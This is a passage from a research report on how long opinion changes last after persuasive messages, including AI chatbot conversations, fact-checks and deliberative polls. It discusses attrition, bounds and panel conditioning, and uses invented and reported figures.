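| Fact-checks, 24 experiments | 17,629 | 1 week | 49% |
| Fact-checks, six issues | A smaller part of the same sample | More than 2 weeks | 34% (interval −7% to 76%) |

Opinion changes based on better reasons do not always last longer. One-sided articles still had half of their effect after a month, while accurate corrections lost half of theirs in a week. The comparison is rough because the studies used different people and questions, and a belief about a single fact may fade differently from an opinion about tax.

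The fact-checks count against the necessity claim more directly. An accurate correction gives someone a good reason to change her mind, and the reason is just as good two weeks later. If she weighs and accepts it, then gradually returns to her old view because she forgets it or hears the false claim again, her change was reflective even though it faded.

A defender of the necessity claim can reply that the people who drifted back had never weighed anything. They may have just taken a fact-checker's word that a statement was false. An experiment by Chong and Druckman, reviewed by Hill and colleagues, gives this reply some support. Strong arguments about urban growth changed people's opinions, but 21 days later most of the change had gone, except in a small group with the highest need for cognition, whose opinions lasted. However, need for cognition is a general liking for thinking, and doesn't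 show how much anyone thought about these particular arguments.

The reply also implies a limit that researchers could test. If reflective changes always last, then no more than about 49% of the fact-checks' immediate effect can have been reflective, because the rest had gone within a week. This assumes that the control group did not move towards the truth by itself, as the control group in the tutoring experiment did. If a separate measure of thinking showed that 80% of the immediate effect came from people who had weighed the evidence, the necessity claim would be false. The limit falls as the delay grows, so a defender of the claim has to say how long a reflective change must last.

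To settle the matter, researchers would have to measure people's thinking when they receive the correction. They could randomly give people strong evidence, weak evidence or only a fact-checker's verdict, and ask half of each group to explain in their own words why the claim is false. People who weigh the evidence should be moved more by strong evidence than by weak. If the explainers showed this pattern and kept nearly all of their change while the others lost theirs, the defender's reply would look right. But if explaining raised the immediate effect of strong evidence from 10 points to 20, and both effects halved within two weeks, thinking would have made the correction more persuasive but no more durable.

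The follow-up should also ask people whose opinions have drifted back to recall the evidence, then ask for their opinion again without showing them anything new. If recalling the evidence restores the changed opinion, they had kept the reason for it, even though their first follow-up answer didn't reflect it.

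## Why opinions drift back after a persuasive message

The effect of a message can shrink for reasons other than forgetting. The woman who opposes a charge on driving into her city two months after a chatbot persuaded her to support it may have forgotten the argument about cleaner air that won her over. A shopkeeper may have told her what the charge would cost him. Or she may always have disliked new charges, and the conversation overcame that dislike only for an evening.

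The effect can also shrink because the control group catches up, even if no treated person changes her mind. In the invented example at the start, the effect would also have dropped from 11 points to 5 if the treated group had stayed at 62 and the control group had risen to 57 because newspapers had printed the chatbot's argument. The conversation would then have brought people to a view a month earlier than they would otherwise have reached it. Most of the decay in the tutoring experiment happened this way.

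These causes give different evidence about whether the first change was reflective. The control group catching up is no evidence either way. Forgetting is weak evidence against reflection, since people forget good reasons as well as bad ones. A return to an old disposition is somewhat stronger evidence against it, because it suggests that the message never changed what the old opinion was based on. If the woman returned to her old opinion because the shopkeeper had the better argument, she was reflecting when she did so, regardless of how she had come to support the charge.

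### Competing messages

Chong and Druckman (2010) gave people an argument on one side of an issue and, in many cases, the opposing argument later. People who first read that limits on urban sprawl preserve open space, and later that they raise housing costs, ended up opposing the limits. Druckman, Fein and Leeper (2012), in *A Source of Bias in Public Opinion Stability*, describe this as the usual pattern, in which the first message fades and the latest one dominates. But people who had formed strong opinions after the first message mostly kept them.

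Druckman and colleagues repeated the experiment with 547 students and local residents at Northwestern University, in four weekly sessions. The issue was whether the government should provide health insurance for everyone. In the first week, some people read two articles saying that universal coverage would reduce inequality, and others read two saying that it would cost too much. In the fourth week, they read two articles from the opposite side. In the two sessions in between, some participants read about unrelated topics, such as 3-D films.

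On a seven-point scale, average support in the control group was 4.90 in the first week and 4.95 in the last. Support fell from 5.43 to 4.47 among participants who read about inequality first, and rose from 3.75 to 5.35 among those who read about costs first. Another group read one article of each kind together in the first week, and its average stayed close to the control group's throughout. The arguments cancelled out when people read them together, but when people read them three weeks apart, their opinions moved toward the later one.

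People who weigh everything they have read should end up with about the same opinion whichever side they read first. These two groups ended 0.88 points apart. They may have simply adopted the view they read last, but people who fairly weigh whatever they remember will also lean towards the later articles if they have forgotten the earlier ones.

The experiment cannot show how much participants had forgotten, because no group read one side in the first week and then nothing more about health care. Estimating this from the other groups seems unreliable. Averaged over all the groups that read them first, the inequality articles raised support by about 0.64 points and the cost articles lowered it by about 1.24. If the later articles had the same effects, and these added to what remained of the earlier effects, about 19% of the cost articles' effect was left after three weeks, compared with 118%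 of the inequality articles' effect. Such a large difference suggests that the effects did not simply add up, or that the averages are too imprecise for the calculation.

### Randomizing the counter-message

A researcher can supply the missing group by randomizing what people hear later. Half of the treated group and half of the control group receive a counter-message just before the follow-up, and the rest receive nothing. The averages might look like this (again, the figures are invented):

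| Group | Right after the first message | Follow-up without counter-message | Follow-up with counter-message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated | 60 | 58 | 49 |
| Control | 50 | 50 | 46 |
| Effect | 10 | 8 | 3 |

The effect starts at 10 points. At follow-up, it is 8 points among people who heard no counter-message and 3 points among people who heard one. So of the 7 points lost in the second group, 2 would have been lost anyway, and the counter-message removed the other 5.

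Researchers should also give the counter-message to half of the control group. In the table, it lowers support by 9 points in the treated group, from 58 to 49, and by 4 points among people who never received the first message, so only 5 points of the drop are a loss of the first message's effect. The Miami canvassing experiment found no such extra loss after its opposing advertisement. Where one does occur, it suggests that the counter-message answered the particular reasons these people had accepted, though people who start higher on a scale also have more room to drop.

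An ordinary follow-up would blend the two columns. If 40% of people came across the counter-message in daily life and reacted the same way, the effect would be 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 3 = 6 points. The researcher would report a persistence ratio of 0.6 and might blame the loss on shallow thinking, although half of it came from hearing the counter-message. Even the randomized design doesn't explain the first 2 points of loss, which could come from forgetting, old dispositions or other things people heard in the meantime.

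### Repetition and free choice

In the two middle sessions, Druckman and colleagues had some of the other participants read eight more articles making the same argument as the first two. Others had fifteen minutes in each session to read whatever they liked, or nothing, from a collection of 35 articles on health care and other subjects. The table gives each group's difference from the control group, calculated from the averages.

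| Reading in the middle sessions | Side read first | First week | Fourth week, after the opposing articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | Inequality | +0.53 | −0.48 |
| Unrelated | Costs | −1.15 | +0.40 |
| Eight more on the same side | Inequality | +0.73 | +0.45 |
| Eight more on the same side | Costs | −1.40 | −1.13 |
| Free choice | Inequality | +0.66 | +0.24 |
| Free choice | Costs | −1.16 | −1.00 |

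With repetition or free choice, opinions no longer flipped, although the +0.24 is not statistically distinguishable from zero. People who read eight more articles on one side ended up having read ten different articles for that side and two against it. A fair-minded reader might well give the ten more weight, so these people were not necessarily being stubborn.

Those who chose their own reading are a better test, because they all had access to both sides. In each session, people who had started with inequality opened about one more article for universal coverage than against it, while people who had started with costs opened 0.7 to 0.8 more against it than for it. Those who had first read both sides, or neither, chose evenly. By the fourth week the two one-sided groups were 1.24 points apart, compared with 0.88 for the groups whose opinions had flipped. The one-sided groups' opinions lasted,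 but they depended at least as much as the flipped opinions did on which side people happened to read first.

Druckman and colleagues conclude that a stable opinion may be the product of a biased search rather than of considering alternatives. The evidence that biased reading itself kept the opinions in place is weaker, because people chose their own articles instead of being randomly assigned them. Controlling for their initial opinions, their choices in the third week only weakly predict their final opinions, and their choices in the second week don't predict them at all. Searching may also have made people think more about their opinions, or just feel surer of them.

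Certainty rose by 0.7 to 1.1 points after repetition or free choice, compared with 0.2 in the control group. It rose even among people who had first read both sides and whose opinions had not moved, so people can become more certain without being persuaded. The one-sided groups also judged the opposing articles less effective and were less likely to leave an email address to receive more information about health care. Their opinions had become persistent and resistant to change, and they seemed less interested in finding reasons to revise them.

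Health care was a prominent issue at the time. Druckman and colleagues suspect that people would seek less information about a minor issue. If so, the first message would probably fade as it did in earlier experiments.

### What people watch afterwards

Outside an experiment, the counter-messages people encounter depend largely on where they get their news. In 2020, Broockman and Kalla paid regular viewers of Fox News, a conservative American channel, to watch its rival CNN for 30 days. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *On media diets, partisan filtering, and getting uncomfortable* (2022), they selected roughly 800 people who reported watching 14 hours of Fox a week and rarely watched CNN. Of these, 92% called themselves Republicans. More than 300 received $15 an hour to watch CNN and took regular quizzes on what they had seen.

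*Consuming Cross-Cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes* (2025) reports that Fox viewers learned from CNN and that their attitudes became more moderate. In *Priority Theme Spotlight*, Picot describes the experiment's evidence for *partisan coverage filtering*, in which a network reports or omits information depending on whether it helps the network's side. This suggests that the viewers had kept some of their opinions because they never heard the facts that would have changed their minds. However, they may have kept watching Fox as well as CNN during the experiment. Truth or Fiction quotes Broockman and Kalla as saying that they did not explicitly tell people to stop watching Fox.

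Broockman and Kalla paid Fox viewers to watch CNN for a month. If the viewers' old opinions returned after the payments ended, they may have forgotten what they learned, or they may have gone back to Fox. Going back would mean they no longer heard CNN's reporting and heard more of the other side, and either could reduce the effect. Broockman and Kalla could have separated these explanations by continuing to pay a random half of the viewers. If the change in opinion lasted among those still watching CNN but faded among the rest, the cause would be the change of channel rather than shallow thinking during the first month. The same ambiguity affects America in One Room, a deliberative poll in which some opinions moved back after participants went home.

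Lavigne, Fogarty and colleagues, in *Inattention and Differential Exposure*, found signs of a similar process in beliefs about fraud in the 2020 US presidential election. A fact-check lowered belief in false claims of fraud by 0.20 points on a four-point scale, including among people who approved of Donald Trump. But about half of Americans saw no articles about fraud in their ordinary browsing. Trump supporters who did see them mostly saw sceptical ones, but they were more likely than Biden supporters to see articles that left the claims unquestioned, including after reading sceptical coverage. Lavigne and colleagues cite earlier work showing that seeing unquestioned claims after sceptical coverage can undo a correction. Their own browsing records show that some people had this exposure, but don't show whether it changed their beliefs back.

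Some effects fade even when exposure continues. *The consequences of online partisan media* reports an experiment during the 2018 US midterm campaign that changed people's online news habits for at least eight weeks. Their knowledge of recent events improved only briefly, but their trust in the mainstream media stayed lower for up to a year.

### Settled dispositions and active updating

Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, compare two models of how a person's answers change over the years. In the *active updating model*, each answer starts from the previous one:

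y(t) = y(t − 1) + v(t)

In the *settled dispositions model*, each answer starts from a fixed tendency that the person acquired earlier in life:

y(t) = U + v(t)

Here y(t) is the answer in survey t, U is the fixed tendency, and v(t) is the influence of current events, conversations and anything else. In the updating model, a persuasive conversation shifts the starting point for every later answer, whereas in the settled model it affects only the current answer and the person returns to U by the next survey.

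Three surveys are enough to tell the models apart. Imagine a man who rates his support for a policy at 2 out of 7 in 2008 and at 6 in 2010. If he has updated, the best prediction for 2012 is 6. If both answers are departures from a settled tendency, the best prediction is their average, 4. Kiley and Vaisey therefore estimate how much weight the more recent answer deserves:

predicted y(3) = α + β × [φ × y(2) + (1 − φ) × y(1)]

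When φ is 0.5, the two earlier answers are equally informative and there is no sign of updating. As φ approaches 1, the older answer's contribution falls to zero. The number β measures how well past answers predict the next one, and α is a constant.

They applied this test to 183 questions and scales from the General Social Survey, which interviewed the same Americans three times over four years. The results fitted the settled model better than the updating model, and most of the observed change did not last. Lasting change was somewhat more common among younger adults than older ones, and in public behaviour such as attending church than in private attitudes.

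If most adults return to a settled opinion after most influences, that is a likely reason why opinion change decays in persuasion experiments too. But careless answers produce the same pattern. If the man ticked 6 by mistake in 2010, his next answer will look like a return to his old opinion, and such errors push φ towards 0.5. Someone who updates between every pair of surveys can also look like a person with a settled view who answers erratically. And if an argument moved everyone in the country by the same amount, the shift would appear in α and not in φ. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) adds that longer-running panels have found attitude changes after major life transitions, which conflicts with the conclusion that lasting change is rare in adults.

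Neither model accounts for people's reasons. Kiley and Vaisey count any lasting shift as updating, whatever caused it, and a settled disposition can come from childhood habit or years of thought. If the woman had studied driving charges for a decade before a fluent chatbot changed her mind for an evening, her return to her old view may have been more reflective than the initial change.

### Changing back for a good reason

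Suppose instead that she worked carefully through the chatbot's evidence on air quality and decided that the charge was worth paying. A month later she learns that the buses are already too full to carry the people who would give up driving, and she turns against it. Both changes were reflective, although a follow-up survey would find that nothing remained of the first. But her good reason for changing back does not show that the first change was reflective, because she would have had the same reason if she had agreed only because the chatbot was friendly.

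Researchers could vary the quality of the counter-message to test whether people change back for reasons. If a good argument removes 5 points of the original message's effect and an empty slogan removes 1, people are responding at least partly to the argument. If both remove 5, people are probably following whatever they heard last.

An opinion may last only because nobody has challenged it, as with the health beliefs before McGuire attacked them. Members of a closed group may keep their beliefs because its leaders keep critics away. In the invented experiment, the ratio of 0.8 comes from people who heard no reply. The same ratio among people who had heard a strong reply would be better evidence of reflection, if they had listened to it. One way to check would be to ask them to restate the reply in their own words.

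## Who answers the follow-up, and how repeated questioning changes answers

Some people never answer a follow-up survey, and those who do have usually answered the same questions before. Either problem can make a faded effect look durable.

### When the wrong people return

Suppose that a month after the conversation about the driving charge, its effect has completely disappeared. Each group has 100 people, of whom 50 rate the charge at 70 out of 100 and 50 rate it at 30, so the true average is 50 in both groups. In the control group, 35 people of each kind answer the follow-up. In the treated group, some opponents found the chatbot irritating and ignore the invitation. These are the results in two versions of this invented case:

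| Who returns | Supporters (70) | Opponents (30) | Return rate | Average | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control group | 35 | 35 | 70% | 50.0 | |
| Treated group, if ten opponents stay away | 35 | 25 | 60% | 53.3 | 3.3 |
| Treated group, if ten extra supporters also return | 45 | 25 | 70% | 55.7 | 5.7 |

Losing ten annoyed opponents creates a false effect of 3.3 points. This is *differential attrition*, dropout that differs in amount or kind between the treated and control groups. If the conversation also interests ten supporters who would otherwise have skipped the survey, the return rates become equal but the false effect grows to 5.7 points. Equal return rates therefore don't prove that the same kinds of people returned.

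If the same kinds of people drop out of both groups, the comparison among those who remain is fair. The main limitation is that the result describes only people who answer follow-up surveys. But a researcher can still get the persistence ratio wrong by dividing the returners' later effect by everyone's immediate effect. Both effects should come from the same people. Suppose the immediate effect was 10 points overall but 14 among those who later returned, and 7 points remain at follow-up. Dividing 7 by 10 gives a ratio of 0.7, but the returners kept only half of their change, so the correct ratio is 0.5.

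Dropout can also begin before the immediate measurement. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments on theories about the 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and the 2025 killing of the activist Charlie Kirk. Half of the participants were assigned to talk to an AI system that argued against such theories. The others were assigned to read a list of facts or to debate with the AI whether cats or dogs make better companions. In the Trump experiment, 32 people in the debunking group quit before finishing, compared with 3 in the other two groups combined. If the AI had annoyed the people who quit, leaving them out would exaggerate its effect. The researchers kept them in the analysis and assumed their beliefs had not changed.

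### Comparing and reweighting the returners

Researchers usually have everyone's earlier answers, so within each group they can compare people who returned with people who didn't. In the invented case where ten opponents stay away, they would notice that 70% of treated supporters returned but only 50% of treated opponents. They should also compare the answers that returners and non-returners gave right after the conversation. If the treated people who returned had moved further than those who stayed away, the follow-up probably overstates how much of the change remains.

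They can then correct for the difference by *reweighting*, which gives more weight to the kinds of people who were less likely to return. Treated opponents had a 0.5 chance of returning, so each one who returned counts as 1/0.5 = 2 people. Treated supporters had a 0.7 chance, so each one who returned counts as 1/0.7, or about 1.43. The 25 opponents now count as 50 people and the 35 supporters also count as 50, so the average is 50 again and the false effect disappears.

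Weighting works perfectly here because whether people returned depended only on their earlier opinions. If the opponents who came back were the ones who had since become more favorable to the charge, doubling their weight would not recover the views of the opponents who stayed away.

The follow-up to the Kirk experiment shows how much these checks can matter. About a month later, 85.7% of the believers in the debunking group returned, compared with 81.6% of the other believers, a difference that was not statistically significant. But on one of four measures, belief in a cover-up, returners in the debunking group had scored somewhat lower right after the experiment than dropouts, while returners in the control groups had scored higher than dropouts. This kind of dropout exaggerates the effect of debunking. Belief in other popular conspiracy theories was 3.3 points lower in the debunking group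 on a 100-point scale, but reweighting reduced the difference to 2.3 points, which was no longer statistically significant. In the Trump follow-up, return rates were almost identical and reweighting hardly changed the results.

### Asking some of the missing people again

Another remedy is *double sampling*, in which researchers randomly choose some of the people who didn't return and try much harder to reach them. In the invented case where ten opponents stay away, 40 treated people are missing, 15 supporters and 25 opponents, and their average is 45. If the researcher persuaded a random half of them to answer and got the same average, she could combine it with the average of those who had returned to get 0.6 × 53.3 + 0.4 × 45 = 50. Unlike reweighting, this doesn't require her to know why people stayed away.

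In *Combining Double Sampling and Bounds to Address Nonignorable Missing Outcomes*, Coppock, Gerber and colleagues (2017) tried double sampling with 1,980 online workers. Some had read an article describing American voters as moderate, and others had read one describing them as polarised. Ten days later, the researchers offered them $1 to estimate how typical Democrats and Republicans would answer policy questions, and 536 did not respond. The researchers then offered $4 to 100 randomly chosen nonrespondents, and 72 answered.

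Coppock and colleagues calculated *worst-case bounds* by filling in every missing answer with whichever end of the scale would make the effect smallest, and then with whichever would make it largest. The effect among the original returners was 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 6. The extra answers narrowed the bounds on the true effect from between −1.54 and 1.71 to between −0.34 and 0.57, which still included zero.

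The method depends on people answering late as they would have answered on time. This is a particular problem in persistence studies, because a decaying effect will be smaller by the time the researcher reaches the non-returners. The second attempt should therefore follow the first as soon as possible. The larger payment might also change their answers.

### Lee bounds

Researchers who can't reach the people who dropped out can still calculate how much differential attrition might matter. Lee (2008), in *Training, Wages, and Sample Selection*, developed a method for this while studying an American job-training programme, which could affect who found work and therefore whose wages could be compared. The same calculation applies to survey dropout.

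In the invented case, 60% of the treated group and 70% of the control group return. Suppose that the conversation may have driven some people away from the follow-up but didn't attract anyone to it. Then some of the returning controls are people who would have stayed away if they had been in the treated group. Their share of the returning controls is

(0.70 − 0.60) / 0.70 = 1/7

One seventh of the 70 returning controls is ten people. The researcher doesn't know which ten to remove, so she calculates both extremes. She removes the ten controls with the highest answers and compares the average of the rest with the treated average of 53.3. She then puts them back, removes the ten with the lowest answers, and compares again.

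| Control answers used | Supporters | Opponents | Control average | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 70 | 35 | 35 | 50.0 | 3.3 |
| Without the ten highest | 25 | 35 | 46.7 | 6.7 |
| Without the ten lowest | 35 | 25 | 53.3 | 0 |

The effect must lie between 0 and 6.7 points among people who would have returned whichever group they were in, whom *Generalizing Trimming Bounds for Endogenously Missing Outcome Data Using Random Forests* (2023) calls always-responders. The true value is 0 because the people the chatbot drove away were opponents, but the researcher can't know that. If the immediate effect among always-responders had been 11 points, the persistence ratio could be anything from 0 to 0.61. Worst-case bounds on the effect for all 200 people would run from −33 to 37 points.

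If more treated people than controls return, the researcher trims the treated answers instead. In the Kirk follow-up, the gap in return rates was only about four percentage points, so the trimmed share was about one in twenty. Even so, the reduction in belief in other conspiracy theories could have been as small as 1.1 points or as large as 5.7. When sampling error was also included, the data were consistent with no effect.

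Trimming a larger share can leave the direction of an effect unknown. In a field experiment on working with AI, *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) had to trim 24% of the control results on one task and 29% on a second. The effect on the first task stayed negative, between −7.0 and −3.3, but the effect on the second could have been anywhere from −1.6 to 1.9.

These bounds depend on the assumption that treatment changes people's willingness to return in only one direction. If it drives away ten opponents and attracts ten supporters, the return rates are equal, so the researcher trims nobody and reports the false effect of 5.7 points. Lee describes a more cautious version, from Zhang and Rubin, that drops the assumption and trims both groups. Here it would remove 30 of the 70 answers in each group and give a range from −20 to 35 points, which includes the true effect but is too wide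 to be much use in judging persistence.

### How questions change later answers

Even if everyone returns, the earlier questions may have changed their answers, an effect called *panel conditioning*. A person may remember her last answer and repeat it, or she may want to look consistent. She may also start thinking about driving charges only because a researcher asked her about them. Sturgis, Allum and Brunton-Smith's *Attitudes Over Time* develops this idea as the *cognitive stimulus hypothesis*, which holds that being interviewed may lead people to think about a topic afterwards, discuss it with friends or look for information.

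Kraemer, Silber and colleagues (2022) draw on a 2021 review in which Struminskaya and Bosnjak identify three mechanisms of conditioning, the effect of earlier surveys on later answers: reflection, the wish to give socially acceptable answers, and *satisficing*, or giving a merely adequate answer to save effort. Kraemer and colleagues add that conditioning is most likely when the surveys are close together, so a follow-up after two days is more likely to be affected than one after two years.

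The evidence on how much conditioning matters is mixed. Warren and Halpern-Manners (2012), in *Panel Conditioning in Longitudinal Social Science Surveys*, argued that social scientists should worry about it more. With Torche, they later examined the 2006, 2008 and 2010 rounds of the General Social Survey and found convincing evidence that it biases answers to at least some questions (*Panel Conditioning in the General Social Survey*, 2017). However, Binswanger, Schunk and Toepoel (2013), in *Panel Conditioning in Difficult Attitudinal Questions*, found no systematic difference between the preferences of new and experienced respondents, although new respondents said "don't know" more often.

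Both findings could be right, since conditioning may affect some questions and not others. Conditioning could also make individuals firmer in their views without moving the average. *Panel conditioning and scale reliability*, which used a long-running British survey, notes a general view that any effect on the overall distribution of answers is negligible. It examines whether repeated questioning makes people's political answers more consistent with one another.

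### What a control group cannot remove

A control group that answers the same questions at the same times removes any change that questioning causes equally in both groups. It does not remove the effect of people repeating different answers. In the invented example at the start of the report, the treated group averaged 62 right after the conversation and the control group 51. Suppose that a month later the real averages would be 57 and 52, but that 40% of each group repeat their earlier answer. The treated group then reports 0.6 × 57 + 0.4 × 62 = 59, and the control group reports 0.6 × 52 + 0.4 × 51 = 51.6. The effect appears to be 7.4 points instead of 5. If m is the share of people who repeat themselves and R is the true persistence ratio, then

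observed ratio = m + (1 − m) × R

With m = 0.4 and R = 0.45, the observed ratio is 0.67. If the conversation's effect had completely disappeared, the ratio would still be 0.4. The formula assumes people who repeat themselves are otherwise like everyone else.

### Skipping the immediate question

Researchers can test for this problem by randomly choosing half of each group to skip the immediate measurement and then giving everyone the follow-up. In the example, the effect after a month would be 7.4 points among people who had answered before and 5 points among those who hadn't, so the earlier question added 2.4 points. Because random assignment makes the halves comparable, researchers can then divide the 5 points by the immediate effect of 11 points in the other half to estimate how much of the effect lasted.

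Capewell, Maertens and colleagues (2024), in *Misinformation interventions decay rapidly without an immediate posttest*, used this design with a video that teaches people to recognise misinformation. After 48 hours, people who had also taken a test right after the video were 0.42 standard deviations better than the control group at distinguishing untrustworthy posts from neutral ones. Those who had not taken the test were only 0.01 standard deviations better. A significant result for one group and a non-significant result for the other do not by themselves prove that the groups differ, but a second study with a game gave very similar results. In that study, the test also helped people remember what they had learned. *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* also links the durability of such training to memory.

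Here the measurement had become part of the treatment. But the test made people practise the skill they had just learned, which an ordinary opinion question doesn't do. This may be why Tappin and Hewitt found that the effects of party cues lasted just as well in people whose opinions weren't measured in the first survey. Neither result necessarily applies to a ten-minute conversation with a chatbot.

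With this design, estimating the difference between the two later effects takes about four times as many people as estimating a single effect in the whole sample with the same precision. Because people who skip the immediate question leave no post-treatment answer for checking selective dropout, some participants still need to answer it.

It also can't show why the question made the effect last. A woman who still supports the charge after a month may be repeating her earlier answer, or the survey may have prompted her to think the issue through. Researchers could make repetition harder by changing the wording and answer scale at the follow-up, and they could ask people for their reasons. If the opinion still lasted and people could explain it, the question might have caused some real reflection, so the researchers could not credit all of that reflection to the conversation.

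### Reading a follow-up study

A reader should first look for each group's return rate as a share of everyone randomly assigned to it, not just those who finished the first survey. The averages in the AI tutoring experiment, for example, cover only people who completed every survey. A study should also compare the immediate answers of returners and non-returners within each group, and calculate the numerator and denominator of the persistence ratio from the same people. If it reports bounds, the reader should check whether they include a ratio near zero.

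The time before the questions were repeated matters, as does whether anyone skipped them the first time. If everyone answered the same question two days apart, a ratio of 0.8 could largely reflect memory of the earlier answer. The same ratio among people answering for the first time would be much better evidence that the opinion had lasted.

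## What deliberative poll participants think months later

A deliberative poll is designed to show what the public would think about an issue if people had time to study and discuss it. The political scientist James Fishkin developed the method because most citizens have little incentive to study public issues when their opinion is only one among millions. These polls are a good test of the necessity claim because the organisers try to create the conditions for weighing reasons and have sometimes surveyed participants again months later.

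### How the poll works

*Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes how organisers recruit a random sample of the public and survey them before they have seen any information about the issue. Participants then receive a briefing on the arguments for and against each proposal, checked beforehand for balance and accuracy by an advisory committee whose members hold different views.

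The participants usually meet for a long weekend. They discuss the proposals in small, randomly assigned groups with moderators, and agree on questions for panels of experts who disagree with one another. On the last day, they answer the original questionnaire again. Where possible, a control group answers the questionnaire both times without reading the briefing or attending.

Unlike citizens' juries, deliberative poll groups do not have to reach a shared decision, and participants answer confidentially. This lowers the pressure to conform, although people who have spent a weekend together may still sway one another by charm or confidence. Discussion seems to matter a good deal, because in earlier polls that tested the parts of the process separately, people who received only the information changed their opinions little or not at all.

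### Opinions after America in One Room

The best-documented case is America in One Room, held in Dallas from 19 to 22 September 2019. NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago, recruited 844 controls and the 523 registered voters who completed the weekend. The participants met in groups of about 13 to discuss immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy, and rated 47 proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour).

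On 26 of these proposals, the two parties were extremely polarised at the start. At least 15% of Democrats had chosen one end of the scale and at least 15% of Republicans the other, and most members of each party who took a side leaned toward that party's end. By the end of the weekend, the parties' averages had moved closer together on 20 of the 26. Republicans moved by as much as 40 percentage points on the most hardline immigration proposals, and so did Democrats on the most ambitious redistribution plans.

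In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) combined each person's answers on the 26 proposals into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative), and asked the same questions again in July 2020. The table shows the participants' average scores, with the last column showing how much of their movement over the weekend remained.

| Issue | Before | Right after | 10 months later | Share of the change left |
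|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 4.34 | 3.17 | 4.01 | 29% |
| Foreign policy | 3.87 | 2.87 | 3.71 | 16% |
| Economy | 4.26 | 4.79 | 4.34 | 13% |
| Health | 4.03 | 3.79 | 3.81 | 96% |
| Environment | 4.04 | 3.91 | 4.12 | None |
| All 26 proposals | 4.14 | 3.87 | 4.05 | 33% |

The overall score understates how much opinions changed over the weekend, because opposing shifts partly cancelled out. Participants as a group moved left on four issues and right on the economy, and within the group, conservatives moved left and liberals moved right.

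The shares in the table leave out the control group, so they are not persistence ratios. Fishkin and colleagues report that the long-term effects appeared to disappear once they accounted for changes in the control group. The persistence ratio for the overall score is therefore not clearly different from zero, although a comparison of this size could easily miss a remaining effect of less than a tenth of a point. *The Lasting Effects of Deliberation on Civic Engagement*, a summary from CDDRL, a Stanford research centre, describes the remaining changes as significant compared with the control group, but Fishkin and colleagues found them significant only compared with the participants' own starting point.

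Participants had gone home to a bitter election campaign, and the follow-up cannot separate the effect of forgetting from that of the campaign's counter-messages. A pandemic had also begun and may have changed what both groups thought about health care, so the 96% in that row is weak evidence that the weekend had a lasting effect.

### Votes a year later

Although the participants' policy opinions had mostly moved back, the two groups planned to vote very differently. In October 2020, 463 participants and 710 controls said whom they would choose for president:

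| | Participants | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| Joe Biden | 59.5% | 44.6% |
| Donald Trump | 31.3% | 40.8% |
| Biden's lead | 28.2 points | 3.8 points |

The two leads differ by 24.4 points. This overstates how many people might have changed their minds, because each person who switches from Trump to Biden changes the lead by two votes. Biden's share of the vote differed by 14.9 points.

Some of that difference probably existed before anyone arrived in Dallas. NORC recruited both groups from the same national panel, but the participants had to give up a long weekend to discuss politics with strangers, while the controls only answered questionnaires. *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* shows that the controls were more likely to be white, to be married and to own a home, and less likely to be graduates. Random assignment would rarely produce so many clear differences. The controls also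 started 0.33 points more conservative on the policy score, more than the 0.27 points the participants moved over the weekend.

Party membership gives a rough idea of how much this could matter. Among those who answered in October, the control group had about 5 percentage points more Republicans and 3 points fewer Democrats than the participants. If everyone in a party voted for its candidate and independents split evenly, the difference in party membership alone would make Biden's lead 8 points larger among participants, about a third of the gap between the groups. Biden's small lead among the controls was also close to the actual result, so if one group was unusual from the start, it was probably the participants.

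Dropout is a less likely explanation. About 89% of the participants and 84% of the controls answered in October, and the two groups of respondents differed in much the same ways as the original samples had. Fishkin and colleagues reasonably conclude that differential attrition did not create the gap. But this also means that the original imbalance was still there.

They dealt with that problem better by using the controls' characteristics in 2019, including their party, policy score and opinions of Trump and Biden, to build a model that predicted how each control would vote. When they applied the model to the participants, its predictions were about right for most of them. But it underestimated support for Biden among people who had started slightly left of centre, with policy scores between 3 and 5, especially those without a college degree. So the weekend may well have affected how some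 people voted, but the raw gap of 28 points is a poor measure of how much.

The model can adjust only for measured differences, and people who agree to a weekend of political discussion may already be more open to changing their vote. Fishkin and colleagues found little sign of this in the first survey, where both groups were about equally likely to say that people who strongly disagreed with them had good reasons. The groups also did not differ significantly on five of seven political knowledge questions.

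### The civic awakening

Fishkin and colleagues attribute the votes to a *civic awakening*, a lasting rise in political engagement. They say the weekend changed participants' policy opinions, and that participants later followed the campaign more closely than controls and were more likely to think their own opinions were worth listening to. At the end of the weekend, participants were no better than before at naming the party that controlled each house of Congress, but ten months later they were, which suggests they had kept learning on their own.

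To test the explanation, Fishkin and colleagues used *mediation analysis*, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. If taking part moves people's policy opinions to the left by a, and each unit of that movement raises the chance of voting for Biden by b, the effect through policy opinions is a × b. Attention to the campaign, confidence in one's opinions and political knowledge helped to explain whether people intended to vote, but not whom they chose. Only the leftward shift in their policy opinions during the weekend helped to explain support for Biden. It raised the chance of voting for him by about 2 percentage points overall, and by about 6 points among people who had started slightly left of centre.

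These estimates assume that nothing unmeasured influenced both the intermediate step and the vote. Someone who was already growing tired of Trump in September 2019 might have moved left in Dallas and voted for Biden a year later, even if the move left did not cause the vote.

The analysis also treats movement to the left as a sign of how deeply someone deliberated. A participant who listened to every argument and kept the same opinions would score zero, and one who moved right after careful thought would score below zero. The analysis therefore can't show that the people who thought hardest were the ones whose votes changed.

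### Shorter follow-ups and later polls

In 2023, about 580 registered voters took part in a similar poll on election rules, according to NORC's *America in One Room*. They met on a video platform that moderates discussion automatically. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *America in One Room* reports much more lasting results from a follow-up survey about three months later. The table gives the percentage of participants who agreed with each position.

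| Position | Before | Right after | 3 months later | Share of the change left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restore the vote to people leaving prison after a felony conviction | 50 | 65 | 58 | 53% |
| Audit a random sample of ballots in every election | 57 | 64 | 64 | 100% |
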